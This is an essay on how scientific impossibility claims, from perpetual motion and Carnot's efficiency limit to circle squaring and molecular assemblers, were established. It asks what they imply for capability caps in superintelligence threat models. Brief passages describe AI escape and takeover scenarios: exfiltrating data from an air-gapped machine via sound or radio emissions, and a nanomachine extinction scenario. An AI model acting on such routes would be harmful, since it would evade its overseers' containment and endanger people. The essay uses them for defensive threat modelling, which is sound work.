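# How Impossibility Results Were Established in Science, and What They Imply for Limits on Superintelligence

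## What an impossibility claim says, and why it matters for superintelligence

An impossibility claim is a claim that no process of a stated class can produce a stated outcome under stated conditions. The best-known examples concern perpetual motion, a machine that does useful work indefinitely without fuel. Capable engineers tried for centuries to build one, and physicists now regard the attempt as hopeless for reasons unrelated to the engineers' skill. Other impossibility claims were proved wrong when somebody did what experts had declared impossible.

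Such claims matter for AI safety because of superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want to defend against such a system write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. These must include what the dangerous actor can and cannot do. A capability cap is a statement in a threat model that the AI cannot do something, or cannot exceed some level, however intelligent it is. Every capability cap is therefore an impossibility claim, and planners can go wrong by including a false one or leaving out a true one.

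A false claim that an AI cannot do something hides a real danger. Suppose planners assume that an AI on a computer without a network connection cannot get data out of the building. Sound and stray radio emissions from the hardware can also carry data, but the planners will not monitor these channels because they believe no data can leave. They will probably learn of the mistake only when the AI exploits it.

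If a threat model puts no limit on the AI, so that it can break any cipher, talk round any guard and foresee any countermeasure, then every defence looks useless and planners have no reason to fund one over another. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who discuss AI systems designing ever better AI systems sometimes tacitly assume that the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. They then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Wulfsohn (2018) describes the same habit in his own thinking in *The tyranny of the god scenario*. He put the probability of a sudden, all-powerful AI well below 50 percent, yet the idea dominated his thinking and other scenarios felt much less real. His essay relies on his own introspection, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the habit has led AI safety researchers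 into bad decisions.

### The parts of an impossibility claim

The standard examples come from the physics of engines, which requires a few definitions. A moving car, a hot stove and a charged battery all have energy, which changes form while its total stays the same. Work is energy that a machine transfers by pushing something through a distance, as a piston does when it turns a crank. Heat is energy that flows from a hotter body to a colder one because of the difference in temperature. A heat engine takes in heat, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest.

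Now take the claim that no engine working between these two temperatures can exceed this efficiency. Efficiency is the work the engine delivers divided by the heat it takes in. The French engineer Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that it has a ceiling, which physicists now write as

1 − T_c / T_h

where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot source and the cold sink, in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). For steam at 800 K and a river at 300 K, the ceiling is 1 − 300/800, or 62.5 percent.

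The outcome this claim rules out is getting more than 62.5 joules of work from every 100 joules of heat. The class of processes is every engine that runs in a repeating cycle and exchanges heat with only these two reservoirs, whatever fluid it uses and whoever designed it. A reservoir is a body so large that its temperature hardly changes. The conditions are the two temperatures and some background assumptions that textbooks often leave unstated.

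The class of processes and the conditions make up the scope of the claim, and changing either can change the answer. Raising the hot source to 1,200 K raises the ceiling to 75 percent. A fuel cell makes electricity from fuel without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so it is not a heat engine and the ceiling does not apply. An ideal gas that expands once against a piston at constant temperature turns all the heat it absorbs into work. The ceiling does not apply here either, because the gas does not return to its starting state and so does not complete a cycle.

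The formula does not include the designer's intelligence. A superintelligence that had to build a heat engine running between 800 K and 300 K would face the same 62.5 percent efficiency limit as Carnot's contemporaries, though it might well build a fuel cell instead, since the limit applies only to heat engines.

A numerical impossibility claim, such as this one, is a bound. Bounds are useful because they let us measure headroom, the distance between present or human performance and the highest performance the bound allows. A power station that reaches 45 percent efficiency between those two temperatures has at most 17.5 percentage points of headroom.

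The University of Houston's *Another Kind of Perpetual Motion* explains that there are two kinds of perpetual motion because two separate physical laws limit the production of useful energy. A machine of the first kind would deliver work without any energy source, which the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy, rules out. A machine of the second kind would run in a repeating cycle, turning heat from a single reservoir entirely into work. An example is a ship that drives its engines with heat from the sea and leaves slightly cooler water behind it. The ship would obey the first law, because the sea supplies the energy, but it would break the second law. Carnot's formula also rules it out, because with only one temperature available, T_c equals T_h and the maximum efficiency is zero.

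Unstated conditions can matter. Carnot's formula assumes that the engine and its reservoirs are uncorrelated, meaning that the state of one carries no information about the state of the other. This assumption is very nearly true for a steam turbine, because the energy at the surface of contact is tiny compared with the energy in the bulk, but it can fail for an engine a few atoms across. Aguilar and Lutz (2024), in *Correlated quantum machines beyond the standard second law*, derived a more general limit that allows for correlations and tested it on a simulated engine made of two oscillators, each with its own small reservoir. At one pair of temperatures, Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of about 53 percent. The engine exceeded that at first, because it drew work from correlations as well as from heat, but lost its advantage over repeated cycles.

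The University of Stuttgart's press release, *More efficient than Carnot* (2025), said in its headline that quantum mechanics "trumps the second law of thermodynamics". Aguilar and Lutz call their result an extension of the law to situations where its standard form does not apply. Their description is better because the limit on steam turbines has not changed.

A no-go theorem is an impossibility claim proved from explicit assumptions. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that a set of physical assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so physicists must abandon at least one of the assumptions, though the proof does not show which. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) lists five things a physicist could give up: the goal, the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework in which the proof runs, and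 background assumptions from elsewhere in physics. People often give up the goal because everything else looks well confirmed, but Dardashti thinks this can be a mistake because some assumptions have much stronger support than others. Measurements support the conservation of energy, for example, while some other assumptions are included only because the proof needs them. He also points out that a theorem that rules out one goal may not rule out a weaker version of it.

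*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) gives an example from outside physics, in which a forest service wants a democratic procedure for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no procedure can satisfy a certain short list of fairness conditions. Most researchers responded by relaxing one of the conditions or restating what they wanted, rather than giving up on fair procedures, and the field grew.

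### Logical, physical and technological impossibility

An outcome is logically impossible when its description contradicts itself or the rules that define it. A chess player with only a king left cannot deliver checkmate, however skilled they are. An outcome is physically impossible when its description is consistent but the laws of nature rule it out, as with either kind of perpetual motion. It is technologically impossible when the laws of nature allow it but nobody can bring it about with the tools, materials and knowledge of the day. Building a powered aircraft was technologically impossible in 1700, although birds were already an existence proof of heavier-than-air flight. An existence proof is a working example, natural or artificial, that shows something is possible.

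Claims of physical impossibility carry a risk that purely logical ones do not, because physicists could be wrong about the laws. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, recalls that the mathematician Edmund Whittaker called principles such as the first two laws of thermodynamics "postulates of impotence". No finite number of experiments can directly establish such a postulate, which Whittaker described as a firm belief that nobody will ever manage to do a particular thing by any method. But he also held that all of thermodynamics follows from its postulates of impotence, so a working perpetual-motion machine would discredit a great deal of otherwise successful physics as well as the postulates themselves.

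Threat models need to distinguish physical from technological impossibility, because a claim of technological impossibility holds only until engineering improves, and a superintelligence would improve it. Ord lists several ceilings at which AI progress might stall, and some of them are technological in this sense. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and even the best possible neural network may make poor use of its hardware. A system that could switch to another kind of chip or algorithm would no longer be bound by those ceilings. Technological limits are still useful in a threat model if the planners attach a time to them. For example, it is far safer to assume that a system cannot build a chip factory within a week than to assume that it cannot build one at all.

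"No known method" is a weaker claim than any of these, because it describes only what people have thought of so far. Its value as evidence depends on how hard they have looked and how much harder a superintelligence could look. People very easily mistake "nobody knows how" for "it cannot happen", and a threat model based on this mistake includes a limit on superintelligence that has almost no support.

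Conditional bounds, which are proved only on the assumption that some unproved conjecture is true, are harder to classify. Many of the limits computer scientists quote on how fast any program can solve a given problem are conditional. If someone refutes the conjecture, the bound is no longer proved, although it may still hold for some other reason.

### Room above the human level, and limits on it

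*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that must still obey the physical laws of our universe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a less demanding and more concrete definition. Its superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish in a tenth of the time or less. The first definition is an idealisation, but it is useful because any limit on such a system also applies to everything less intelligent, including the system DeepMind describes. A limit on DeepMind's system may not apply to the idealised one, and a limit that depends on the AI being only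 somewhat better than people will fail as the AI improves.

A common starting view is that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Heninger and Johnson present the case for this view before questioning how far it holds. They argue that it would be suspicious if humans were near the maximum possible intelligence, and that AI systems already outperform humans at some tasks. If the world is as predictable as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed in 1814, a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit that predictability everywhere.

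*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds a calculation about speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could think about 10,000 times faster than a person. It would also need no sleep and could copy itself. These are reasons to expect a large advantage in thinking, but a biological experiment would still take as long as the cells take to grow.

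The other starting position is that even a superintelligence would have limits. Genewein and colleagues state that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation would still constrain it. Ord argues that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and might find it intractable to predict chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow very fast.

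*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a more sceptical view. It argues that more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but is unlikely on its own to make anything nearly omniscient, because the supply of reliable information about the world is limited. This is hard to dispute. The paper also argues that gathering the missing information takes the collective activity of humans with their instruments, and that no independent AI could do it alone. This second claim is much less secure, because no law of nature prevents an AI from coming to operate telescopes, robots and laboratories itself.

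The sceptical blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) likens today's investment in superintelligence to a race among the carmakers of 1925 to build a car that needs no fuel. A conservation law rules out such a car, so the comparison is an argument against superintelligence only if some law rules that out too. Heninger and Johnson, Ord, and the DeepMind researchers all looked for limits, and none found a law that sets a general ceiling at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems.

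The two starting positions are compatible, and several of these writers hold both. Headroom varies by task. Heninger and Johnson say it can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Small headroom does not guarantee safety, however. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that modest advantages in technology and planning have often let one human group dominate another, and cites the Spanish conquistadors. A cap therefore matters in a threat model only if it blocks a step that the harm requires.

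General limits rarely do this by themselves. Genewein and colleagues concede that the known limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The choice of outcome also matters, because being unable to predict something does not by itself prevent a superintelligence from achieving its goals. In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader objected to Heninger and Johnson that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a superintelligence could do the same.

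How far planners can trust a given cap depends on the evidence for it. People have defended impossibility claims by citing repeated failure, expert opinion, general principles, measurements, derivations from deeper theories, formal proofs, and unproved conjectures. The history of thermodynamics includes examples of most of these, sometimes several for the same claim at different dates. The computing results of 2026 have severely tested the unproved conjectures.

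## Repeated failure and expert opinion

From the 12th century onwards, inventors tried to build a wheel that would turn for ever under its own weight. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II, who proposed fixing weights to the rim that would shift as the wheel turned and keep it from settling. The design reached Europe through an Arabic treatise. In a version that the Marquess of Worcester conceived around 1640, the weights on the right always hang farther from the axle than those on the left, so they seem certain to turn the wheel. But more weights hang on the left, and over a full turn the two effects cancel. Worcester said that he had shown such a wheel to King Charles I, but did not say that it worked.

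By then most trained mathematicians had given up on these wheels, and some had begun to suspect that they were impossible. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin had even correctly calculated the forces on a weight resting on a slope by assuming that such wheels were impossible, though nobody had yet shown this to be true.

### Bessler's wheel

In 1712 Johann Bessler, a German healer and former watchmaker who called himself Orffyreus, began to exhibit wheels that he said turned by gravity alone. He hid the mechanism under a cover and at one point asked £20,000 to reveal it, as much as the British Parliament was offering for a way to find longitude at sea. Prince Karl, the ruler of Hesse-Kassel, became his patron and gave him rooms in a castle, where Bessler built a wheel 12 feet across.

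The prince arranged a public test. On 12 November 1717 officials sealed the doors and windows of the room with the wheel inside. Two weeks later they found it still turning and sealed the room again. On 4 January 1718 it was running at 26 revolutions a minute. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, examined the outside of the machine in 1721 and wrote to Isaac Newton that no external power drove it. Bessler then smashed the wheel and accused 's Gravesande of trying to learn the secret without paying.

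In 1727 Bessler's maid ran away and testified that she, Bessler, his wife and his brother had turned the wheels from an adjoining room. Jenkins thinks nobody can now establish exactly how they did it, but the maid's account agrees with that of Johann Borlach, a mining engineer who had alleged years earlier that one of the posts holding the axle was hollow and concealed a drive. The seals kept people out of the room, but they would not have prevented someone outside from turning the wheel through the post. 's Gravesande dismissed the maid's testimony, writing that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say ...".

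A genuine wheel would have been an existence proof, and the centuries of failure before it would have counted for nothing.

's Gravesande had reasonable grounds to expect that somebody might succeed. Physicists of the time agreed that moving bodies carry a conserved quantity, but they disagreed about what it was. Followers of René Descartes held that it was mass times speed (mv), while Leibniz held that it was mass times speed squared (mv²). Physicists could not easily settle the matter with the instruments they had.

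A body that falls from a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet produces only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. A weight could instead descend the four feet in four separate one-foot drops, giving up its motion to a machine at the end of each. If the conserved quantity is mv (mass times speed), and a one-foot drop yields one unit of it, the four drops yield four units. Throwing the weight back up four feet takes only two. The other two could overcome friction and do useful work, and the cycle could repeat for ever.

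Leibniz agreed that conservation of mv would allow perpetual motion, but he considered perpetual motion absurd and concluded that mv could not be the conserved quantity. If mv² is conserved instead, there is no surplus, because the four drops yield four units and the return trip requires four.

Both men knew that the wheels had always failed. This did not settle their disagreement, because 's Gravesande could reply that the failed wheels did not use his arrangement of drops. He then let weights fall into soft clay and wax, and found that the size of the dents was proportional to the height of the fall, and therefore to v². The experiment changed his mind, and he withdrew the argument in 1722.

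He continued to support Bessler, but now supposed that the wheel used some unknown force of nature. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had suggested something similar, a "mixed" perpetual motion in which another active principle assisted gravity. Leibniz had recommended the wheel to the Russian tsar's physician in 1716 as a valuable invention, despite having called gravity-powered perpetual motion absurd. Jenkins suspects that Leibniz was partly looking for patronage, having fallen out of favour with his employer.

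### The Paris Academy's refusal of 1775

In 18th-century France, people who thought they had made a scientific discovery sent it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. A common subject was squaring the circle, or constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reports that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on it since 1686. The Academy finally lost patience when a valet of the Duke of Orléans sent a paper that put π at 256/81, or about 3.160. Archimedes had shown some two thousand years earlier that π lies between about 3.141 and 3.143.

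On 3 May 1775 the Academy voted to stop examining such papers. The minutes mention only circle squaring, but *Cirkelkvadratur og galskab* (L&R Uddannelse, 2019) confirms that the refusal the Academy announced also covered perpetual motion, trisecting an angle (dividing it into three equal parts) and doubling a cube (constructing the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given one).

Three of the four main reasons the Academy published concerned the people who sent the papers. In more than 70 years, the academicians had found that criticism never dissuaded a circle squarer. A false rumour of government prizes kept drawing in new ones, and some were ruining their families. The other reason was mathematical. James Gregory and Newton had argued that no general method could find the area of an arbitrary slice of a circle, and the Academy took this to suggest that trying to find the area of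 the whole circle was hopeless too.

The academicians knew that they had no proof. Their memoirs for 1701 said that geometers would have declared the problem impossible long ago if they had been willing to settle for strong likelihood. Jacob notes that the one real advance since then, Johann Lambert's proof that π is irrational, had attracted little attention. Lambert's proof would not have established impossibility anyway, since √2 is also irrational and is easy to construct.

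Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, explains how Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837, 62 years after the refusal, that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle or double a cube. Each step with these tools amounts to solving an equation of degree two at most. Any length they can produce is therefore a root of an irreducible polynomial with rational coefficients (one that does not factor into simpler ones) whose degree is a power of two. Doubling a cube of side 1 requires a length x with x³ = 2. The polynomial x³ − 2 is irreducible and has degree three, so no sequence of steps can produce x. Trisecting an angle of 120 degrees also leads to an irreducible cubic. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882, 107 years after the refusal, that squaring the circle is impossible, by showing that π is not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients.

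The Academy was therefore right about all three mathematical problems. It was also right about perpetual motion, though physicists did not establish conservation of energy as a general law until the 1840s.

Lützen finds that for about 1,500 years, starting with Pappus in late antiquity, the great majority of mathematicians believed, correctly, that trisection and cube doubling were impossible with ruler and compass. Some also overestimated what they could prove. Jean-Étienne Montucla, whose histories of mathematics were standard works, wrote in 1758 that people of his day could prove cube doubling impossible. His own argument relied on counting the points where two curves cross, and he assumed without proof that the cubic was irreducible. An expert's claim that something has been proved impossible is only an opinion until someone has checked the proof.

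All three results apply only to the stated tools. Pappus, for example, trisected angles with conic sections, the curves that a plane cuts from a cone. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, observes that amateurs tend to miss this restriction and to think that mathematicians call a problem impossible merely because they have failed to solve it.

The refusal was a sensible way to save the academicians' time, even without proofs. If a correct solution had turned up in 1776, ignoring it would have done little harm. The same mistake could do far more harm to defenders who decide not to guard against something because nobody has yet managed it.

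### How much a run of failures proves

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of failures into a probability. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Weighting each value of p by that probability and taking the average gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

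∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 300 failures, roughly the Academy's count for circle squaring, the chance is 1/302, or about 0.3 percent.

That low probability is for a single attempt. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds after n failures is m/(n + m + 1). After 300 failures, the chance of at least one success in 300 more attempts is 300/601, almost exactly one half. A limit of this sort hardly constrains an actor that can make a great many attempts.

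The answer also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Spreading belief evenly over every value of p gives no weight to p being exactly zero, so no number of failures can lead us to conclude that the task is impossible. If we instead start with even odds that it is impossible, and spread the other half of our belief evenly over the values of p, the same 300 failures raise the probability of impossibility to 301/302, or 99.7 percent. The chance of a success in the next 300 attempts is then about one in 600, rather than one in two.

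A worse problem is that the rule treats each attempt as independent, when inventors copy each other. Suppose that 300 machines are all variants of three designs, and that the variants of a design succeed or fail together. The record then effectively contains three failures rather than 300, and the rule gives a fourth design a one-in-five chance of working. Even this estimate is unreliable, because it assumes that the fourth design is drawn at random from the same pool as the others. Overbalanced wheels are nearly a single design that people rebuilt for centuries. Carnot's 1824 argument was much stronger than a record of failures because it covered engines that nobody had yet thought of. It is similarly unclear how varied the failed attempts to find fast algorithms have been.

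A superintelligence would probably look first at approaches that people have not tried, and past human failures are least informative about those.

Alchemy shows how a history of repeated failure can mislead. Jenkins compares the 17th-century pursuit of perpetual motion to the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. The two would have looked much alike to an observer in 1700, since both had a record of centuries of failure and plenty of fraud. But perpetual motion was impossible, while turning base metals into gold was only beyond the methods people were using.

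An atom's element depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, 80 for mercury and 79 for gold. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons outside the nucleus without changing the number of protons. They typically involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while changing a nucleus usually involves millions, so no furnace or acid could have turned mercury into gold. In 1919 the physicist Ernest Rutherford reported that fast particles from a radioactive source knocked hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen, a reaction that turns the nitrogen into oxygen. In 1941 physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that near-collisions between lead nuclei in its largest accelerator had produced some 86 billion gold nuclei over several years, with a total mass of about 29 trillionths of a gram.

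A sceptic who concluded from the alchemists' failures that no chemical process makes gold would still be right today. It would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever make gold, because physicists have since made it using nuclear reactions, though the alchemists' hope of getting rich this way is no closer to being realised.

### Experts who said no

Mathematicians use proofs both to solve problems and to show that no solution exists. Lützen contrasts this with flight, where the solution was an aeroplane, but an argument that flight was impossible could come only from physics or philosophy. Experts could therefore be confident that flight was impossible and still be wrong.

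Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, wrote in 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. He was declining an invitation to join an aeronautical society and gave no real argument.

In essays published from 1901 onwards, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine large enough to carry a person would need some new metal or new force. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the airspeed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 41 percent faster. A designer also does not have to make a large machine as a scaled-up copy of a small one. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with spruce, muslin and a petrol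 engine.

Rutherford made a subtler mistake in September 1933, when he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had in mind the experiments of the day, in which physicists fired charged particles at a target, and he was right about those. Almost all the particles missed the nuclei, so the experiments consumed far more energy than they released. But the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If each neutron that split a nucleus released two more, the reaction would sustain itself without a beam of particles. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a working reactor in December 1942.

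The writer Arthur C. Clarke generalized such cases into a law in 1962. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Kelvin was 72 when he wrote his letter, and Rutherford was 62 when he gave his speech. Leibniz is an exception to the first half of the law, since he was 70 when he vouched for Bessler's wheel.

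The second half depends on a biased sample. People collect failed denials because they make good stories. Few people retell the story of the model-maker Andreas Gärtner, who correctly denounced Bessler as a fraud, or of the academicians who were right to turn away perpetual-motion machines after 1775. Suppose 50 firm denials by experts turned out wrong. The error rate is 5 percent if experts issued 1,000 denials and 50 percent if they issued 100. The list of 50 mistakes would be the same either way, so we can tell from it that experts are sometimes wrong about impossibility, but we can't tell how often.

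It is more useful to ask what reasons the expert gave and which processes they cover. Newcomb's reasons covered enlarged copies of a flying machine at a fixed speed, and Rutherford's covered beams of charged particles, but both men drew conclusions about every possible method.

An existence proof can expose this kind of overreach without any theory. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but they did not refute Newcomb, because his argument was about size and no flying bird weighs nearly as much as a person. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal's glides were a better counterexample. He made about 2,000 of them in the 1890s on wings he built himself, which showed that wings could carry a man. Powered flight then lacked only an engine and adequate control. An existence proof shows that something is possible at the scale and under the conditions of the example, and a broader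 claim needs an additional argument.

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

One disputed existence proof is directly relevant to AI threat models. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, almost atom by atom by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used the idea in a 2022 scenario for human extinction, in which an AI obtains tiny machines that replicate using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere into people's bloodstreams, and attack on a timer. He called the machines "diamondoid bacteria", after the stiff, diamond-like materials that Drexler's followers favour.

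The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, could never work. He first calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, which is only 12 grams of carbon. Useful assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves in vast numbers.

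Smalley then raised two objections to the copying. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the reaction site, and he thought an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each of them. The manipulators are made of atoms too, so there would not be room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He called the second objection the "sticky fingers" problem, because an atom might bond to the manipulator and fail to come off. Smalley held that both problems were fundamental and that no design could avoid them.

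Drexler replied, most fully in a published exchange of letters in 2003, that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, where they would react by ordinary chemistry. As proof that this was possible, he pointed to enzymes and to the ribosome, which works without fingers of the kind Smalley described. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins by joining small molecules in an order that the cell's genes specify.

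Smalley then switched to arguing that assemblers, if they worked like enzymes, would need water, and that chemistry in water could not produce steel, silicon crystals or the other hard materials Drexler had promised. This was overstated, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. But it did expose a real gap in Drexler's argument. Cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things and copy themselves, but they do it with floppy molecules that jostle about in liquid, and they make many errors that they must then repair. Drexler's designs call for rigid parts that move in a vacuum with almost no errors. No living thing works that way, so the existence of cells does not show that his designs would work.

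Later work has weakened Smalley's universal claim while showing how hard the practical problem is. In 2003 researchers used only mechanical force to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and to put one back, which shows that a tool can sometimes release an atom. In 2004 Mann and colleagues simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool placed the pair easily, but when it pulled away it tore the pair off again in four runs out of five with a germanium tip and in every run with a silicon tip. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip released the pair reliably.

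The physicist Philip Moriarty had criticized Drexler's proposals but agreed to test them, and he began experiments on diamond at the University of Nottingham in 2008. After ten months his group had only a few images of the surface, all too poor to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The group moved to silicon, where it managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Chemists have had more success with softer materials. They have built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere, and they can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes.

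The optimists' forecasts have fared badly. In the mid-1990s Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for the technology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive by 2010.

These decades of slow progress are weak evidence that assemblers are impossible, because few groups have tried to build them and those groups have explored only a small fraction of the possible materials. The slow progress is better evidence that the work needs many experiments. A superintelligence could propose designs and run simulations much faster than people, but the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly for large structures, so it would have to check its approximations in a laboratory. Preparing samples and repairing instruments takes time, and so would building a laboratory that automated this work.

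Smalley's objections are therefore too weak to support a capability cap that rules out assemblers. But a threat model in which an AI has diamond assemblers within weeks also goes well beyond the evidence, which consists mostly of calculations. The uncertainty about assemblers matters less for harms that require only something microscopic that copies itself and spreads from person to person, since bacteria and viruses already do that.

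## The argument from a general principle: Carnot's limit on heat engines

An argument can also start from an impossibility. If nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine, then nobody can build any device that would make one possible, including devices no one has thought of yet. Simon Stevin reasoned this way about weights on slopes in 1586, and Sadi Carnot about heat engines in 1824.

### Stevin's chain of spheres

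Stevin wanted to know how hard one must pull to hold a weight on a frictionless slope. He imagined a triangular block with one sloping face twice as long as the other, and a closed chain of 14 equal spheres draped around it. Four spheres lie on the long face, two on the short face, and the other eight hang in a loop underneath.

If the four spheres outweighed the two, the chain would start to slide towards the long side. But once each sphere had moved into its neighbour's place, the arrangement would be the same as at the start, so the chain would keep sliding forever. Stevin thought this absurd. The same reasoning rules out sliding the other way, so the chain must stay at rest. The hanging loop is symmetrical and pulls equally on both ends, so removing it doesn't upset the balance. Four spheres on the long face therefore balance two on the short one. In general, the pull needed to hold a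 weight on a slope of a given height is inversely proportional to the slope's length. On a slope two metres long that rises one metre, a pull of half the weight is enough.

The result is correct, and anyone can check it with a spring balance. The premise needs some care, though, because a frictionless chain that somebody had pushed would keep moving forever without breaking any law of mechanics. Stevin had to exclude a chain that starts by itself and keeps gaining speed, because such a chain could drive a mill. Carnot later made a similar distinction. He wanted "perpetual motion" to cover any apparatus that creates unlimited work, as well as motion that simply continues.

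### Steam engines in 1824

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines by condensing steam under a piston, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. It wasted a lot of heat by cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke. James Watt avoided this with a separate condenser, which he patented in 1769. Engineers in Cornwall then raised the steam pressure and let the steam expand through two cylinders in turn.

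Carnot compared engines by the volume of water they could raise by one metre for each kilogram of coal. The old engine at Chaillot, in Paris, raised 22 cubic metres. An excellent engine of Watt's type raised about 104, and the best Cornish engine he knew of had raised 195. In 1849 the physicist William Thomson cited a report on another Cornish engine, whose figures work out to about 406 cubic metres. A kilogram of good coal has enough energy to raise roughly 3,000 cubic metres, so these engines turned between 0.7 and 14 percent of that energy into work. *June 12, 1824*, a short history from the American Physical Society, likewise puts the efficiency of early engines as low as 3 percent.

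These figures gave no reason to expect a limit. Inventors were also proposing to replace steam with air or the vapour of alcohol, mercury or sulphur, and nobody could say whether that would help. Carnot, a French army engineer, believed, according to APS, that Britain's better engines had contributed to Napoleon's defeat. He complained that people were still improving engines almost by chance. In his only book, *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he asked whether the improvement had any limit, and whether another substance could do better than steam.

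These questions did not obviously have a general answer. A steam engine has a furnace, a boiler, a cylinder and a condenser, and each can be good or bad in its own way. Thomas Tredgold's standard manual of 1827 covered the parts one at a time, with tables of the properties of different vapours and advice on how wide to make the steam pipes. In *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, Norton (2022) argues that Carnot had the confidence to look for a single theory of all heat engines because his father had already produced one for ordinary machines.

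### What Carnot took from his father

Lazare Carnot, a general and politician as well as an engineer, published an essay in 1783 on what levers, winches, pulleys and waterwheels have in common. He treated every machine as a collection of perfectly hard bodies that do not bounce when they collide. Such collisions destroy some of the mv² (mass times speed squared) that Leibniz had thought was always conserved. For a whole machine, Lazare found that

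ΣmW² = ΣmV² + ΣmU²

where W is the speed of each part before a collision, V its speed afterwards, U the speed it loses, and Σ means a sum over all the parts. The last term is the waste.

Because the waste depends on the square of the speed lost, many small shocks waste less than a single large one. If a part loses 10 units of speed in one blow, the waste is proportional to 10², or 100. Ten blows that take away one unit each waste only 10 × 1², or 10, and a hundred blows of a tenth of a unit waste 1. Lazare concluded that a machine works best when its motion changes by imperceptible degrees. He called the ideal motions "geometrical" and defined them as motions that can run equally well in reverse. An example is a winch that lowers a light weight to raise a heavy one, with both ropes taut. If a rope goes slack, the motion can no longer be exactly reversed.

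His son applied this idea to heat engines, where the counterpart of a shock is contact between bodies at different temperatures. Heat that flows directly from a hot body to a cold one does no work, though it could have driven a piston. The best engine is therefore one in which heat passes only between bodies at almost the same temperature, and such an engine can also run backwards.

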